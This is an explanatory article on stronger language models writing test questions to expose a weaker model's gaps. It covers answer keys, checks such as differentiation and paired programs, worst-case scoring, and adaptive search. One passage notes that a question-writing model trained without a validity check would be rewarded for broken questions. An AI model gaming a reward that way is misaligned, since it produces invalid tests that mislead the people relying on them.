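# Using a stronger language model to write questions that expose a weaker model's gaps

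## What it means for one language model to examine another

A language model can examine another much as an oral examiner questions a student. It writes a question, the other model answers, something checks the answer, and the result influences the next question. Researchers use such systems to measure what a model knows and how well it reasons, and especially to find questions it gets wrong. The older and still usual method is to give every model the same questions, which people wrote or chose in advance.

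In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, asked Flan-T5, a smaller model from Google, which material manufacturers mainly use to make semiconductor devices. Flan-T5 answered "Silicon". GPT-4 marked this right and so went on to ask what advantages silicon has for this purpose. Flan-T5 replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth. This names no advantage, and it is also false, since oxygen is more abundant than silicon even in the Earth's crust. GPT-4 marked it wrong. A fixed test containing only the first question would have recorded only the correct answer.

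### The parts of an examining system

The examiner is the model that writes the questions, and the target model answers them. The answer key is the answer that counts as correct, whether someone wrote it, looked it up or computed it. The judge is the program or model that decides whether the target model's answer matches the key or is good enough. In the silicon exchange, GPT-4 was both examiner and judge, and it marked the answers from its own knowledge, without a written answer key.

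Newer systems separate these jobs. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which ten models took turns as examiner and target model over 3,600 rounds. In each round, the examiner submits a question, an answer key and a procedure for checking the key. A panel of three other models reviews the full submission, and the question goes forward only if all three accept it. The target model then receives only the question. The panel judges its answer by majority vote, and the result goes into a record that the examiner reads before writing its next question.

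An examiner needs some advantage over the target model, or its marks would mean little. Often the examiner is the stronger model. In *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026), a strong and a weak model read the same documents, and the system rewrites the question step by step to widen the gap between their answers. In other work, the advantage is privileged information, meaning documents or tools that only the examiner may use. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its examiner web search and the ability to run Python code, while the target model gets only the question.

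Huang and colleagues also supply a compact way to write down the outcome. For a question x, the failure indicator is

f(x) = 1 if the judge rejects the target model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

The error rate over a set of n questions is then the average of these values:

error rate = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n

An error rate applies only to the set of questions used to measure it, and it includes the judge's mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be scored 1, which counts it as an error.

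A failure case is a single question with f(x) = 1. A failure mode is a recurring kind of mistake that many failure cases share. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a good example of both. It tested a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on a huge number of versions of the same school problem, with the names and numbers changed. In one version, Katy mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15 to 1 and uses 736 teaspoons and cups in all, so the correct answer is 690 teaspoons of sugar. The model needlessly converted the cup of water into 16 teaspoons and answered 360, which is one failure case. Versions with a 1 for cups of water in the ratio accounted for 86% of the model's failures on this problem, and the same conversion kept recurring. The conversion is the failure mode, and it is far more useful to know about than any single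 wrong answer.

What makes the examination adaptive is the choice of the next question. Huang and colleagues write it as

xₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | Hₜ)

Here the history Hₜ contains each question up to step t and its value of f. The rule π takes that history and produces the next question. In a fixed test set, the questions don't depend on Hₜ.

Examiners use the history, though less than one might expect. In Chen and colleagues' tournament, they stayed in the same subject area for their next question 20.2% of the time after a failure and 4.0% of the time after a correct answer. The 20.2% is modest partly because the instructions pushed examiners to spread their questions over six areas. In a separate comparison, removing the tactical advice from the prompt raised the share of follow-ups in the same area after a failure from 24.7% to 35.6%.

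The weaknesses also appeared on new questions. In areas where a target model had already failed, it failed 31.4% of new questions from the same examiner, compared with 7.1% in other areas. With a different examiner, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. This is decent evidence that the examiners were finding weaknesses in the target model and not just isolated hard questions. However, it depends on the panel's verdicts, which no human experts had systematically audited.

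### Why fixed test sets were not enough

One reason to have one model examine another is that fixed test sets become less informative as models improve. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, a 2025 survey by Cao, Hong and colleagues, points out that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74% to 95% within two years. A question that every model answers correctly no longer helps to tell models apart, and easy questions reach that point first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the informative share of a test set shrinks as the set ages.

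Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They call a test set saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest level observed and too close together to distinguish the models reliably. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty of that gap. By this measure, 29 of 60 test sets showed high or very high saturation. The exact count deserves some caution because the index treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which inflates the uncertainty and therefore the saturation. Changing this adjustment for test size leaves the order of the test sets much the same but moves most of them into a different category. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 sets were private.

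A separate problem is leakage, where test questions end up in training data and a model can then score well from memory. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four base models (models before any training as assistants) keep generating text after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, in one case including the typo "examble". Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 test sets from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last of the four. That correction is harsh because it also denies credit for problems the model could have solved unaided. Still, a lead that depends on leaked questions is weak evidence of ability, and an examiner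 that writes its questions on the day of the test largely avoids the problem.

Even a fresh and difficult test set produces a ranking that doesn't show what a given model lacks. Two models with 90% accuracy may fail on entirely different things. People also choose the questions before seeing either model fail, so if a wrong answer hints at a weakness, nobody can follow it up with further questions within the test.

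### From human adversaries to question-writing models

Before language models took on the job, people wrote the questions and revised them in response to a model's answers. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid writers received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that a current model would misclassify. If the model got it right, they tried again. Other people then checked the successful attempts. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and repeated the process.

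Confirmed model errors fell from 18.33% of the examples in the first round to 8.60% in the third. The average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4, but some of that increase came from raising the limit from five tries to ten. Checking was essential because it ruled out more than a third of the apparent errors in the first round, which had made up 29.68% of the examples.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform with four language tasks. They proposed measuring a model's quality by its error rate against human writers, and argued that for systems people rely on in critical settings, the average case is much less interesting than the worst case. Fooling models was getting harder, and they expected that expert linguists would have to take over from crowd workers. The work was already slow in the 2019 project, where each confirmed error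 took between three and six minutes on average, depending on the round.

The next step was to automate the adversary, which researchers had already done for image models. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (2020, first circulated in November 2019), Shu, Liu and colleagues built a program that picks each test image based on how the model did on earlier ones. They compared the usual way of testing to a standardised test and their own to an interview. In 2023, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions for other language models. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) also uses the interview idea, with one model modifying questions for another, giving feedback on the answers and asking follow-ups.

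### Average case and worst case

The 2019 examiner's lasting contribution is its scoring method. Shu and colleagues imagine testing a self-driving car on a million ordinary images and one that shows a baby in the road. A car that always keeps driving would score 99.9999%, even though it would hit the baby.

Their remedy separates the thing tested, z, from the way the test presents it, s. For images, z is an object and s covers matters such as lighting and camera position. For language, they suggest, z would be a meaning and s the choice of words. The ordinary score averages over presentations. The examiner's score takes the worst presentation of each thing and averages only afterwards. With the failure indicator from above, for N things,

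worst-case score = [maxₛ f(z₁, s) + … + maxₛ f(z_N, s)] / N

Suppose an examiner tests two models on four facts, with five wordings of a question for each fact, or 20 questions in total. Model A answers incorrectly on one wording for the first fact and one for the second. Model B gets all five wordings wrong for the first fact but answers every question about the other three correctly.

| | Wordings failed, for each of the four facts | Average error rate | Worst-case score |
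|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/20 = 10% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Model B | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5/20 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |

A is better on average, so someone who asks casual questions will meet fewer errors with it. B is better in the worst case, which matters to someone who needs a fact to come out right however a user phrases the question. That person can count on B for three facts and on A for only two. Taking the maximum over the facts as well would give both models a failure score of 100%, as it would any model that fails even once.

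However, nobody can try every presentation, so the measured score depends on how hard and how cleverly the examiner searches. Shu and colleagues tested two image classifiers on 55 kinds of object, using the object of each kind that the classifier recognised best. One classifier, ResNet34, gave the right label an average probability of 69.03% under random conditions. An examiner trained with reinforcement learning lowered this to 13.13% after 500 steps of search. A second examiner, which used a different search method and started from a similar level, lowered it only to 45.55% in the same number of steps. The true worst case may therefore be worse than the one a particular search finds.

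The search found real weaknesses, at least where the researchers had planted them. They trained a classifier without any views from above or below. For the object they plotted, a can, the failures the examiner found included two large clusters at those angles.

### Finding, estimating and ranking

People bring different aims to an examination, and a result that serves one of them can mislead about another. Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation have long kept some of these apart. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish the search for any failure at all, which they call falsification, from the estimation of how probable failure is. (Between the two they place the search for the most likely failure.)

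Finding where a model fails means producing questions with f(x) = 1, preferably of many different kinds, regardless of how often such questions come up in practice. An estimate of how often the model fails does depend on that frequency, because it is the average of f(x) over questions drawn from a stated distribution P, such as the questions that users of a product ask.

Good models rarely fail, which makes their failure rates hard to measure. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of one in a million, takes about ten million randomly drawn questions. To reduce that number, they draw questions from a second distribution, Q, which favours inputs that tend to cause failures. They then multiply each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P is the original distribution, to correct for the bias.

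Suppose a model fails on only one kind of question, which makes up 1% of ordinary use. If an examiner devotes half its questions to that kind, it will measure an error rate of 50%. Multiplying each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 recovers the true rate of 1%. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer model runs this way. The method works because their questions come from templates, so the probability of each question is known both in ordinary use and in the examination. When an examiner improvises questions in free text, this ratio is unknown, and the error rate it reports applies only to the examination.

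Ranking models requires a test that favours none of them. The first-round test set that Nie and colleagues collected does not meet this requirement, because it contains only examples that one particular BERT model got wrong, so that model scores 0% on it. RoBERTa, trained on the same two older datasets, scores 47.6%. On SNLI, an ordinary test set for the same task, the BERT model scores 91.3% and RoBERTa 92.6%.

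## Writing the questions and the answer key

The examiner needs the right answers whether the aim is to find failures, estimate their frequency or rank models. But a language model can easily ask a question that it cannot answer. Before Bai and colleagues built their examiner, they had GPT-4 mark another model's answers to Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, and 18 of 100 verdicts were wrong. They blamed this mainly on gaps in GPT-4's knowledge and had it write the questions too, so that it could stay with subjects it knew.

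### Questions from memory

Bai and colleagues picked 1,000 domains at random from the categories Google uses for search trends. GPT-4 wrote ten questions for each, 10,000 in total. They prompted it to vary the kinds of question and to ask only about things it understood thoroughly. About a fifth of the questions can be answered with a single fact, such as which organisation publishes the World Economic Outlook report. The rest need an explanation or analysis, for instance of how divorce affects children.

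GPT-4 then answered its own questions, and human experts checked a random sample of 100 answers and found them all correct. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is a good result for a model working without reference material.

The questions were easy. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of them, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, on 96.5%. GPT-4 graded the answers itself and may have been generous, but even so, a set like this can reveal little more about either model. It was more informative about models that had not been fine-tuned on conversations, such as LLaMA-65B, which got full marks on 62.9% with five sample answers in its prompt.

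The accurate keys and the easy questions probably have the same cause. An examiner model that stays with topics it can answer reliably will mostly write questions about well-documented things, which other models have learned from much the same text. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without looking anything up, the two strongest target models answered all of them correctly, and the median accuracy across the models tested was 95%.

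Asking a model for harder questions isn't enough to get questions that are both difficult and reliable. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) prompted a model to make school mathematics problems more complex. They read 100 of the results and found flaws in 34. Three leading models of the time still scored between 82.5% and 88.9% on the set, so the questions weren't very hard either.

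### Giving the examiner something to look up

AutoBencher's solution is privileged information. If c is a topic and I is the information that only the examiner receives, the procedure is

(q, a) ~ examiner(I, c)

â ~ target(q)

The examiner writes the question q and the key a together, with access to I. The target model produces its answer â from q alone. The contents of I depend on the subject.

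For factual subjects, the system searches Wikipedia for the topic and passes the most relevant articles to GPT-4 Turbo, which uses them to write the questions and answer key. Each question has to be answerable without the article, and the article has to support the answer in the key.

One of the topics was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. With the retrieved material in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the question "What was a byproduct of Ford substantially increasing his workers' wages?" and the answer key "Giving them the means to become customers". It only had to find a statement in the text and turn it into a question, whereas the target model has to recall the answer without seeing the text.

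The answer key in this example is incomplete, because Ford's higher wages also reduced staff turnover. A target model that mentions turnover gives a true answer that doesn't match the key. An article that shows an answer is right rarely shows that it is the only right one. Some questions also depend too much on the wording of their source. One about the Permian extinction asks for a carbon isotope ratio "below normal", with the key "2.0 to 2.5% below normal", which is hard to understand without the original sentence.

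For mathematics, the examiner writes a question together with a Python program that calculates the answer. The system runs the program and uses its output as the key. The target model must answer without Python. In one question, the target must find the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then getting tails on a coin. The program's output, 0.08333 or 1/12, is correct, but the topic was the probability of two *dependent* events, and the die roll doesn't affect the coin toss. Running the program doesn't reveal that the question misses its topic, and it also wouldn't reveal that a program solves a slightly different problem from the one in the text.

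For other languages, the examiner writes a question and key in English from Wikipedia articles, and a language model then translates both. This takes advantage of models' tendency to reason better in English. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for languages with few written resources, because the translating model is weak in them too. One would expect the largest gaps in those languages. The translated questions were also much easier than the others. The best model got about 11% of them wrong, compared with 32% in economics and 51% in mathematics.

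### Testing a model that knows more

An examiner that can look things up can write questions it couldn't have answered unaided. The examiner in AutoBencher was the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and one of the target models was the April version. Without the articles, the April version answered only 53% of the history questions, 62% of the economics questions and 50% of the science questions correctly. The two versions differ, but the examiner probably wouldn't have done much better from memory.

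Having an article to read also lets a model write questions that expose gaps in a stronger one. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on human-written economics and science questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. But it missed 36% of the economics questions and half of the science questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for AutoBencher. A few wrong answer keys would explain only some of those misses.

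The articles account for only part of this difficulty, because AutoBencher also searches for topics on which models score badly. When Li and colleagues switched off the adaptive part of that search, the best model's error rate in economics fell from 32% to 21%. That is still far above the 0% they measured when the examiner had no articles.

A result obtained this way describes the target model without tools such as web search or code execution. If people use the model in a product that has these tools, many of the gaps may never show. A test of the whole product has to give the target model the same tools, and the examiner then needs a different advantage. Li and colleagues suggest giving the examiner more computing time, or using tasks that are easier in one direction than in the other.

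### Choosing tools while writing

AutoBencher gives the examiner different help depending on the question's subject. Huang and colleagues instead let the examiner choose between web search and Python, both for writing a question and for working out its answer. In their experiments, the examiner mostly used Python to write the questions and a more even mix of Python and web search to answer them. Having both tools suits questions that need a current fact, an exact calculation or both.

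If the code crashes, the examiner receives the error message and can try again up to three times. If it still fails, the system discards the question and doesn't count it towards the experiment's fixed number of questions. Code that runs but calculates the wrong thing can still get through.

The examiner can also write a question without either tool by rewording an existing one. The original answer key remains valid as long as the meaning stays the same. These questions test whether a model is sensitive to wording, and they exposed fewer failures than those the examiner wrote with tools.

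Huang and colleagues restrict their system to questions with a definite answer, so the judge can compare each answer with a reference without deciding what a good answer would be. They leave open-ended questions to future work, so the system doesn't yet test the quality of a model's arguments or advice.

### Starting from the answer

Calculus has a good example of a task that is easier in one direction. Finding the integral of a function can be very hard, while differentiating a function is routine. An examiner can therefore begin with the answer. Take the function

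F(x) = √x (eˣ − 1)

Its derivative is

f(x) = [eˣ(2x + 1) − 1] / (2√x)

The question gives f and asks for its integral, and the answer key is F (up to a constant). This f comes from *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where a model called the examiner proposes both functions. SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, then differentiates F and checks that the result equals f. The examiner had only 4 billion parameters, but its problems were challenging for models from the same family with 8, 14 and 32 billion.

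Lai and colleagues also train their examiner to write harder questions, which makes the check more important. The examiner's reward for a question x with key a is

reward = V(x, a) × [1 − accuracy of the solver]

V is 1 if the check accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and the solver is a model that attempts the question several times. If the solver succeeds in one attempt out of four, a valid question gets a reward of 0.75. A question with a wrong key looks extremely hard because no correct answer matches the key, but its reward is 0. Without V, the examiner would get the highest reward for broken questions. Any system that looks for questions with low scores runs the same risk, whether or not it trains the examiner.

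Few subjects have a check as exact as differentiation. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues use simple rules to remove malformed questions, then use a language model to check the rest. They acknowledge that the model's check is less reliable.

Patel and colleagues found a way to work from the answer without an exact check. A model that writes a hard problem and then solves it to get the key will get correct keys only for problems it can solve. Their system, CHASE, instead starts with an easy problem and builds on it. Suppose the answer to the first problem is that Jack has 4 pens. The examiner adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now and asks how many Jill has, which makes the new answer 12. The combined problem doesn't state the 4, so the target model has to work it out before it can multiply. The examiner can repeat this until the problem takes eight steps.

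Each addition is about as hard as an ordinary school problem, so other models can check it reliably. Two of them solve the new part separately, and if either answer differs from the key, the system discards that part. The target model, however, has to solve the whole chain. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve an eight-step problem about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

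The best model scored 65.4% on the finished mathematics set, after Patel and colleagues had discarded roughly three quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could solve. Judging from their figures, GPT-4o-mini must have solved roughly 80% to 90% of the problems before this filter. But they applied the same filter to the problems from direct prompting, and the three models that scored 82.5% to 88.9% on those scored only 59.8% to 65.4% on the CHASE problems. So the construction does make problems harder, even if the filter accounts for a good part of the low scores.

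CHASE applies the same idea to reading. The examiner invents a question, such as how a tenant can refuse a rent increase, and an answer with several points. It writes long documents and distributes the points among them, then adds material that answers similar questions, such as how to raise the rent when subletting. A second model checks that every point of the answer appears in the documents and that none of the distracting material belongs in the answer.

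GPT-4o wrote these questions and documents and also served as the judge, yet as a target model reading the documents, it answered only 55.3% of the questions correctly. The researchers had again removed some of the easier questions. The answer key is correct because GPT-4o wrote the documents to fit it, so the test measures careful reading, not knowledge of actual tenancy law.

### Comparing separate solutions

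Programming offers another kind of check, because a problem often has both a clever solution and a simple, slow one. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a problem for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write only the slow one correctly. The program has to decide whether two rows of cards, containing letters and wildcards, can be made to match. Each wildcard can become any of seven letters, and the player may reorder each row. Claude's program tries every replacement. Ten wildcards give 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million, so the program is too slow for long rows, but it provides a reliable answer key for short ones.

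*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) writes new programming problems and checks them by comparing two solutions. A model takes a problem from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and adds, removes or changes some of its conditions. It then writes a fast solution and a slow one to the new problem. The system runs both on test inputs that include all the small cases, large random ones and some that should make inefficient programs run out of time. It keeps the problem only if the two solutions' outputs agree wherever the slow one finishes.

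A model also writes the test inputs, so they need their own check. The model writes three programs for rejecting invalid inputs, and the system picks the one that does best on 40 examples, 30 of which are only slightly invalid. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the resulting tests on existing problems. The tests' verdicts agreed with the official ones 98.7% of the time on 720 recent Codeforces problems and 91.1% on a larger set, for which the researchers used an older model.

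For the new problems, the comparison removed 27% and raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. If these figures describe the same batch, the filter removed about 10 problems with a wrong solution and 17 with a right one out of every 100. Losing those 17 is acceptable when new problems are easy to generate. The 6% of kept problems that still have wrong solutions are harder to remove. One model writes the problem and both solutions, so the same faulty reasoning can appear in both programs, which will then produce the same wrong output.

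Only about 4.2% of the problems were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them, but they show that an examiner can write programming problems beyond its own ability without any documents to consult. A problem isn't necessarily interesting just because its solutions agree. Human experts found that the model mostly recombined familiar techniques. The model o3's own ratings of quality barely correlated with the experts' ratings (0.07), while the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with one another. An examiner that keeps the questions it rates most highly is therefore unlikely to keep the ones an expert would choose.

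Agreement is much weaker evidence when it comes from repeated attempts by one model. R-Zero, a system in which a model trains on questions written by another copy of itself, uses the solver's most common answer as the key. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) points out that this key becomes less reliable as questions get harder. If a model makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, that mistake becomes the key, and the four correct attempts are marked wrong. A slow program partly avoids this problem because it reaches the answer by a different, simpler method.

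### What each method can ask

The source of the key limits the questions an examiner can ask.

| Method | What makes the key trustworthy | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (Bai and colleagues) | The examiner keeps to subjects it knows well | Obscure facts and problems near the limit of its ability |
| Retrieved articles (Li and colleagues) | A document supports the answer | Facts missing from the source, and questions with many good answers |
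| Calculation in Python (Li and colleagues) | A program computes the answer | Questions whose answer no short program can compute |
| Translation from English (Li and colleagues) | An article supports the English original | Languages that the translating model handles badly |
| Tools chosen during writing (Huang and colleagues) | Web sources or working code support the answer | Questions without a definite answer |
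| Reversing an easy operation (Lai and colleagues) | Differentiation confirms the integral exactly | Subjects without such an operation, and integrals with no formula as their answer |
| Building from small steps (Patel and colleagues) | Other models check each simple part | Problems that depend on one difficult idea |
| Fast and slow programs (Zhou and colleagues) | Two different solutions give the same output | Problems without a simple solution that works on small cases |

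## Searching for what the weaker model gets wrong

An examiner that can produce reliable answer keys still has to choose what to ask. If the target model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly, about 19 out of 20 questions picked at random will test things the model can already do. Adaptive search does better by using earlier results to choose the next question. It has to choose between a question similar to one the model has just failed, which will probably produce another failure, and a question on a new subject, which may reveal a different weakness or nothing at all.

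### Feeding back the scores for whole topics

In AutoBencher, Li and colleagues use a simple loop. The user names a broad subject, such as history, and the system then goes through these steps:

1. The examiner proposes five topics that it expects to be difficult.
2. The system removes obscure topics. In factual subjects, it keeps a topic only if the Wikipedia article has more than 500,000 views.
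3. The examiner writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, using its privileged information.
4. The target model answers them, and the system adds the topic and the model's accuracy to a list.
5. The examiner reads the whole list and proposes five new topics.

Eight rounds cover up to 40 topics and 2,000 questions. A run uses about 750,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which cost about $15 in 2024. Writing the questions uses roughly three quarters of the tokens.

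Li and colleagues illustrate the list with three history topics: important events in the Second World War (90% accuracy), key figures in the industrial revolution (93%) and the history of science (70%). The examiner should keep its topics close to the history of science. The difference between the other two means little, because an accuracy of about 90% on 50 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points. The examiner also isn't told which questions the model missed, so it can't check whether the 15 failures in the history of science have anything in common.

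After the last round, the system scores every topic again, this time using the accuracies of a larger group of models. If the M models have accuracies a₁ to a_M, with mean ā, two of the scores are

difficulty = 1 − max(a₁, …, a_M)

separability = [|a₁ − ā| + … + |a_M − ā|] / M

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Suppose four models score 60%, 56%, 52% and 48% on a topic. The difficulty is 0.40. The mean is 54%, and the scores are 6, 2, 2 and 6 points from it, so the separability is 0.04.

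To choose a topic, the system adds the difficulty, ten times the separability and a third score for novelty, which is high when the models rank differently on the topic than on existing tests. The factor of ten puts the scores on a similar scale, so difficulty and separability each contribute 0.4 in the example, for a total of 0.8. A topic on which all four models scored 5% would have a higher total, 0.95, from difficulty alone, despite having no separability. Faulty answer keys can produce this pattern, and the scoring gives only limited protection against them.

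The system then writes a larger set of questions on the selected topic. This is a sensible precaution because the most extreme of 40 topic scores is probably due partly to chance.

To find out what the feedback contributes, Li and colleagues ran a version in which the examiner never saw the list. They asked it for important, difficult and varied topics, and kept the final scoring. The best model's error rate fell from 44.0% to 25.7% in history and from 47.5% to 14.4% in science, with a smaller fall in economics. Separability fell too, for example from 0.042 to 0.037 in history. An examiner without feedback tends to suggest well-known topics, and the final scoring can only select from what the examiner suggests.

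### Following up individual answers

An accuracy figure for a whole topic gives the examiner little information. *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead bases its search on individual answers. It divides the examiner's job among three roles, Examiner, Questioner and Assessor, and GPT-4 plays all three.

The Examiner breaks a task such as mathematics into categories and lists up to six test points in each. For every test point, the Questioner writes five starting questions. The target model answers them, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with its own reference answer. A score of 3 or less counts as a failure. The Questioner then reads earlier questions with their scores and writes a new one meant to score lower. It does this ten times, and each new question is added to the history with its score.

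Next, the Assessor reads the failed answers and average scores, then either proposes a test point missing from the list or ends the search. The Examiner accepts a proposal only if it covers something important and differs enough from the existing points. Because the proposals are based on the target model's results, the list becomes specific to that model. For example, in a category about writing for an imagined situation, the Assessor added business and financial scenarios for Llama 2 7B, but poetic and satirical ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

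The failures can be surprisingly basic. Mistral Large gave about 82.82 degrees as the largest angle of a triangle with sides 7, 24 and 25. The correct answer is 90 degrees, since 7² + 24² = 25².

Cheng and colleagues report how often each search produced a failure:

| Target model | Following instructions | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.3% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 69.0% |
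| Llama 2 13B | 39.7% | 86.1% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.3% | 76.9% | 59.8% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 74.1% | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 60.9% | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.2% | 43.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Large | 20.3% | 33.9% | 26.4% | 26.8% |
| GLM-4-Air | 17.8% | 33.4% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.7% | 15.7% | 21.5% |

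These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the table is useful for judging the method but not current models. The order of the averages closely follows (with a rank correlation of 0.95) the ranking in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But human annotators accepted only 87.3% of the reference answers in a sample of 150, so some answers counted as failures were probably correct.

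The follow-up questions produced many of the failures. For Llama 2 7B, Cheng and colleagues report a failure rate of 56.8% for the follow-ups in the instruction task, compared with 43.3% for the whole search. If both figures come from the same run, with five starting questions and ten follow-ups for each test point, the starting questions must have had a failure rate of only about 16%. The same calculation gives about 74% for mathematics, where the follow-ups reached 96.1%. By these estimates, the follow-ups raised the failure rate far more in the instruction task, where the model did fairly well on the starting questions.

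Three complete runs on Llama 2 7B produced similar failure rates, such as 43.3%, 47.7% and 45.5% for instructions, but Cheng and colleagues note that the problems found varied from run to run. A stable failure rate therefore does not guarantee that a search has found every problem, or that another run would find the same ones.

### Searching near earlier failures

AutoDetect's test points come from GPT-4, which may miss whole subjects. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead searches Wikipedia, divided into 28.8 million passages from 7.1 million articles. Its method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), relies on the idea that a model that fails on one passage is likely to fail on similar ones.

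The search begins with 40 passages from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o turns each passage into multiple-choice questions and rewords them, giving 25 questions per passage. If the target model gets more than half of them wrong, the passage becomes a source for the next round. The rewordings keep a passage from being selected just because the model fails on one phrasing.

To find new passages, SEA represents every text as a list of numbers called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. For a source with embedding a and a candidate with embedding b, the similarity is

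similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Comparing a source with all 28.8 million passages would be slow, so SEA first looks for articles with similar summaries and then compares the source with passages in those articles. It retrieves the 50 closest passages for each source and draws 40 at random from the results for the next round.

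SEA records which sources led to which later failures. It stops using a source when the passages descended from it have an average error rate below 50%. It also removes used sources from the collection so that the search can't return to them.

Twenty rounds of 40 passages, with 25 questions per passage, add up to 20,000 questions. Writing them cost between $28 and $33 per target model. Getting the answers cost $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini but $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which produces long chains of reasoning even for multiple-choice questions.

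Following the weaker model's failures helped Song and colleagues find more of them. When they chose the passages at random, the cumulative error rate hardly rose over the rounds. With the full method, it rose steeply and then levelled off. Without the step that drops unproductive sources, it began to fall behind the full method's rate after a few rounds.

Song and colleagues also compared SEA with AutoBencher, which they ran on the 13 Wikipedia categories to produce 2,000 questions. On average, the eight target models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's. The largest reported gap was for DeepSeek-V3, at 42% and 26%. However, SEA searched separately for each model's weaknesses, while all the models answered the same AutoBencher questions. Adapting to each model should give SEA an advantage, so the comparison can't show that its way of searching is better.

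Their other comparison is even less informative. They report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model invents test tasks from its own knowledge. But they counted failed tasks for that system and failed passages for SEA. A task and a passage aren't equivalent, so neither that ratio nor the reported 599-fold saving in cost per error means much.

SEA's main limitation is that it searches by subject. Song and colleagues acknowledge that its results depend on the 40 passages it starts with. It also has difficulty finding a weakness that spans many subjects. When they asked a language model to describe the failures in two groups, one mainly about culture and the other mainly about health and science, trouble with chronology appeared in both. Because SEA moves between passages on similar subjects, it has no direct way to get from a wrong date in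 art history to a wrong date in medicine.

They also tried to widen the search by training a small model to predict which questions a target model would fail. The small model's accuracy stayed below 70%.

### Choosing between new topics and variations

The searches described so far divide their questions between old and new subjects in fixed ways. In ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues base this division on the results, using Monte Carlo tree search. The method is best known from programs that play board games, where it directs most of the computing time to promising moves but still tries the others occasionally.

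The system first gives the target model questions from an existing test set until the model has failed some of them. The failed questions become the first nodes of two trees. In the macro tree, the examiner looks for new topics. The system groups the questions asked so far by their embeddings, shows the examiner one typical question from each group, and asks for a question on something different. In the micro tree, the examiner stays on the same topic and changes details of a failed question, such as names or properties.

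Each node stores a question and its result, and the search expands a node by writing a new question based on it. Let N(v) be the number of times the search has expanded node v or the nodes below it, and E(v) the number of failures this produced. When the search is at node u and has to choose a branch, it calculates for each branch v

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for rarely tried branches, scaled by the exploration weight β. The search follows the branch with the highest score and uses the same rule to choose between the macro and micro trees.

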